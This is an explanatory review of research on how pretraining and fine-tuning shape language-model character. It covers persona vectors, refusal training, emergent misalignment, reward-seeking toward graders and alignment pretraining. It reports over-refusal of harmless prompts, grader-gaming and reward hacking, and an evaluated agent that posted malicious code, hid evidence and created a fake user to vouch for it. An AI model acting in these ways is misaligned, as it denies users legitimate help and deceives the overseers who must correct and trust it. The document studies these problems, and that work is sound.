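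The persona vectors also change over training. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, though this is far above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity near zero. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most results were similar, but evil vectors from the first 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the tuned version. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call a persona vector a summary, not a complete account of the mechanism.

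### Three ways of learning to refuse

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training the same base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests. They used ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that reason about safety before answering, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They then tested the models on 420 harmful prompts, many of them disguised, and on 250 harmless prompts that look harmful.

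| Training | Llama: harmful prompts that succeeded | Llama: harmless prompts refused | Gemma: harmful prompts that succeeded | Gemma: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

After plain SFT, Llama refused more than half of the harmless prompts and still complied with a third of the harmful ones. Gemma trained with reasoning refused almost none of the harmless prompts. If tuning only amplified one cautious character from the base model, we would expect the results to be more alike.

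Nguyen and colleagues also found differences inside the networks. In each model, they computed a refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless prompts much as a persona vector separates traits. All three kinds of training moved this direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions also differed from each other. The directions from SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning.

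Models with different refusal directions may still refuse in the same way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories, and these had similarities below 0.5 even though each could steer the model. A better test is to copy activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and see which parts of the network affect refusal. In Llama, one attention head had an especially large effect after SFT, as did a late feed-forward layer after training with reasoning, while ORPO spread the effect over many feed-forward layers. The training method therefore helps determine how a model computes a refusal.

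The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because ORPO needs pairs of responses and so used a different set of prompts. It also doesn't show that the base models lacked what they needed to refuse. In eight of the nine tuned models, even the earliest layer had an effect on refusal, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that concepts of harm come from pretraining. The most natural reading is that tuning took concepts the base models already had and connected them to refusal in new ways. Someone who tested only the models' behavior could call this reweighting, even though the computation behind that behavior had changed.

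### An argument for training on approval

The obvious worry about preference training is that a model will learn to get people's approval by any means. One possible reply, based on the persona selection model, depends on three premises.

1. Base models contain characters who do what people mean.
2. Training selects among the characters in the base model.
3. Approval favors those characters over ones that merely seek approval.

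If all of this is true, a model trained on approval learns what its raters intend. The argument fits everyday experience with current assistants, which usually interpret requests sensibly. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) claims that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they prefer, and that they could not do so ten years ago. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also says that most current models are "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future ones.

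### Helpful, flattering and harmful characters

Base models contain helpful characters. Three sample answers in the URIAL prompt are enough to bring one out, and Lu and colleagues found an Assistant-like direction that is already present before tuning.

Base models also contain undesirable character traits. The final OLMo-3-7B base model was given suitable descriptions of Alex, and 72% of the pairs of continuations it wrote for the evil trait passed the filters for trait and coherence. Sycophancy, which is more relevant to the concern about training on approval, had its own persona vector from early in pretraining. This is unsurprising, since books and forums contain many flatterers, con artists and employees who tell the boss what he wants to hear.

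So the premise is true but isn't enough to support the argument. A character that understands what people mean isn't necessarily well-meaning, because a skilled flatterer needs the same understanding. The outcome also depends on how common each kind of character is in the base model. If raters reward well-meaning characters and flatterers equally, pure reweighting doesn't change their relative odds.

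### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence that training selects among characters is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to answer simple programming requests with insecure code expressed wishes to harm humans or take over the world, though the training examples mentioned neither.

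Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would answer such a request that way. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, or at least not a conscientious assistant. If training raises the probability of characters who would have written the examples, it raises the probability of malicious characters, who also say malicious things about other subjects.

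A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. When the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Writing insecure code is consistent with being helpful if the user asked for it. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting, and its effect is hard to explain if the model merely learns to produce a certain kind of code.

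Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and identified the internal feature that controls the misbehavior most strongly. Raising or lowering the feature's activity makes the misbehavior more or less common. In pretraining text, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened something already in the model, as the persona selection model predicts.

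But if training selects whole characters, the people who approve individual responses may not know which character they are selecting. According to Qureshi's summary, the effect can occur even when every training example looks harmless, because the model combines innocent clues with what it learned in pretraining and infers a broader character. If so, checking examples one by one isn't enough. Qureshi also warns that common remedies, such as mixing in good data or fine-tuning the model again on good behavior, may hide the misalignment instead of removing it.

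Emergent misalignment can also arise without anyone choosing bad examples. Hubinger notes that models have become misaligned simply because they reward hacked during training. A model rewarded for cheating on a coding test may learn that the Assistant is the kind of character who cheats.

This evidence doesn't show that training only selects among existing behaviors. Nguyen and colleagues' refusal experiments suggest that training also rearranges how a model computes its answers, and long reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it almost never solved before. The premise is most plausible for short fine-tuning on conversations and least plausible for long training on tasks unlike anything a person described in a text would do.

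### Why approval may not tell the two apart

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that approval favors characters who do what people mean. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain that a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Training then rewards both equally. More varied training examples may not help, because a model that predicts the grader correctly will score well on those too.

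When raters make mistakes, approval can actively favor the wrong character. Suppose we treat fine-tuning as an update of beliefs about who is speaking, with the training responses as evidence. For a sincere character and one who seeks approval, the odds after training are

$$\frac{P(\text{seeker} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{sincere} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{seeker})}{P(\text{sincere})} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{seeker})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{sincere})}$$

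where *x*ᵢ is a prompt and *y*ᵢ the response that raters approved. Say that sincere characters start out 1,000 times as common, and that training uses 1,000 approved responses. In 990 of them the raters judged well, and both characters would have answered in the same way. In the other ten, the raters approved a pleasant answer that was wrong. The seeker would have given that answer with probability 0.8, and the sincere character, who sometimes makes honest mistakes, with probability 0.2. Each of the ten multiplies the odds by 4, and 4¹⁰ is about a million, so the seeker ends up about 1,000 times as likely as the sincere character.

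Real training is much less thorough than in this example, and Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning purely as an update of this kind is somewhat too strong. But the example shows why a 99% accurate rater may not be good enough. Raters who notice flattery and mark it down select mainly against clumsy flatterers, because a character who can predict the raters well will flatter only those who like it.

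Seeking graders' approval becomes a better strategy than trying to help only once a model knows a good deal about them. Weak models may lack this knowledge, which could be one reason approval training has worked as well as it has. Højmark and colleagues expect this protection to fade because newer models understand more about how developers train and test them.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

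To tell the two kinds of model apart, researchers have to create cases where the grader's preferences differ from the developer's. A capable model may disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt, or recognize a test, so Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The more the two copies' behavior diverges, each toward what its documents say the grader rewards, the more the model follows its grader.

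They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning on capabilities. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it would be honest and can complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
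| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations, by varying amounts. Comparisons between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everything it read in the documents.

Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

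These results don't directly refute the argument for approval training. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they are not the model that OpenAI released, and their reward came mostly from automatic graders rather than from people's approval of conversations. But the results show that training can make a model attend more to its grader and less to what its developers want. They also count against the idea that a well-meaning character will prevail automatically. The late version was honest 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so an evaluation under only that condition would have made it look trustworthy.

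### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In Field's paraphrase, he worries that RLHF rewards high scores rather than genuine help, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

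Christiano's example was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and set up a second agent, which posed as a user of the software and vouched for the request. The agent faked support that it couldn't earn, as we would expect from a character that treats people's judgments as obstacles. However, this isn't a case of flattering a rater during training, and one incident can't show how common such behavior is.

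In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month, he says he expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Changing the characters before tuning

If approval can't reliably separate sincere characters from those who seek approval, developers might try to make the sincere ones more common before tuning begins. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the training text was replaced or supplemented with synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. Another model was trained on synthetic documents in which the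 AI behaves badly.

The researchers then gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions for an AI assistant and recorded how often it picked the misaligned one. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered | Misaligned choices, scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
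| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row matters most. The model was trained on an average of about 2,800 documents describing the right choice for each covered question, so its success on those questions could be little more than recall. But it did just as well on scenarios without matching documents. The other differences are harder to interpret. A model guessing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% and 51% may reflect random guessing as much as bad character.

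All four models then went through the same SFT and preference training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with the aligned documents 9%. The ordinary model's odds of misbehaving were about eight times the other model's before tuning and about five times afterwards, though the prompts weren't quite the same. This is good evidence that the starting distribution can matter after light tuning.

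However, the model trained on text about misaligned AI was slightly worse than the ordinary one before tuning and better afterwards. If the tuning had multiplied the same odds by the same factor in both models, their order wouldn't have changed, so this result isn't evidence for pure reweighting. The paper suggests that a model trained on more examples of bad behavior may represent it more clearly, making it easier for post-training to target.

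Adding aligned documents only in the final 1% of base training reduced misaligned choices in tuned models to 15.2%, nearly as low as the 13.2% reached by adding them throughout pretraining. But the documents didn't protect against emergent misalignment. The tests were also simple two-way choices, and post-training included no reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

That last omission matters because such training may teach a model to pursue reward. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that a model might avoid this if it starts reinforcement learning with robust values that aren't centered on reward.

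OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a form of this idea on a model the size of o4-mini. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and a second copy on as many documents about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this step. They then trained all three to reason, using SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

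| Kind of test | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Two-way choices like those in *Alignment Pretraining* | Aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst, but with smaller differences |
| Conversations, such as tests for deception or blackmail | Both kinds of document about equally good, and as good as or better than no documents |
| Agent tasks, such as coding problems that can be passed only by cheating | No significant difference on average |

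The effect was therefore clearest on questions that resembled the documents and mostly disappeared on others. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI scored higher than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about AI safety may make the subject more salient, whether the AI in them is aligned or misaligned. Scores on most of the conversation tests also rose during reinforcement learning, which had a larger effect than the documents.

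The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. OpenAI used somewhat fewer synthetic tokens than even the late-stage version of *Alignment Pretraining*, and it tested only one kind of document, which may not be the best kind. Its models also had no preference training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better starting point would help approval training select the right character. The experiment does suggest that a character from pretraining can lose much of its influence during reasoning training, at least when nothing in that training rewards keeping that character.
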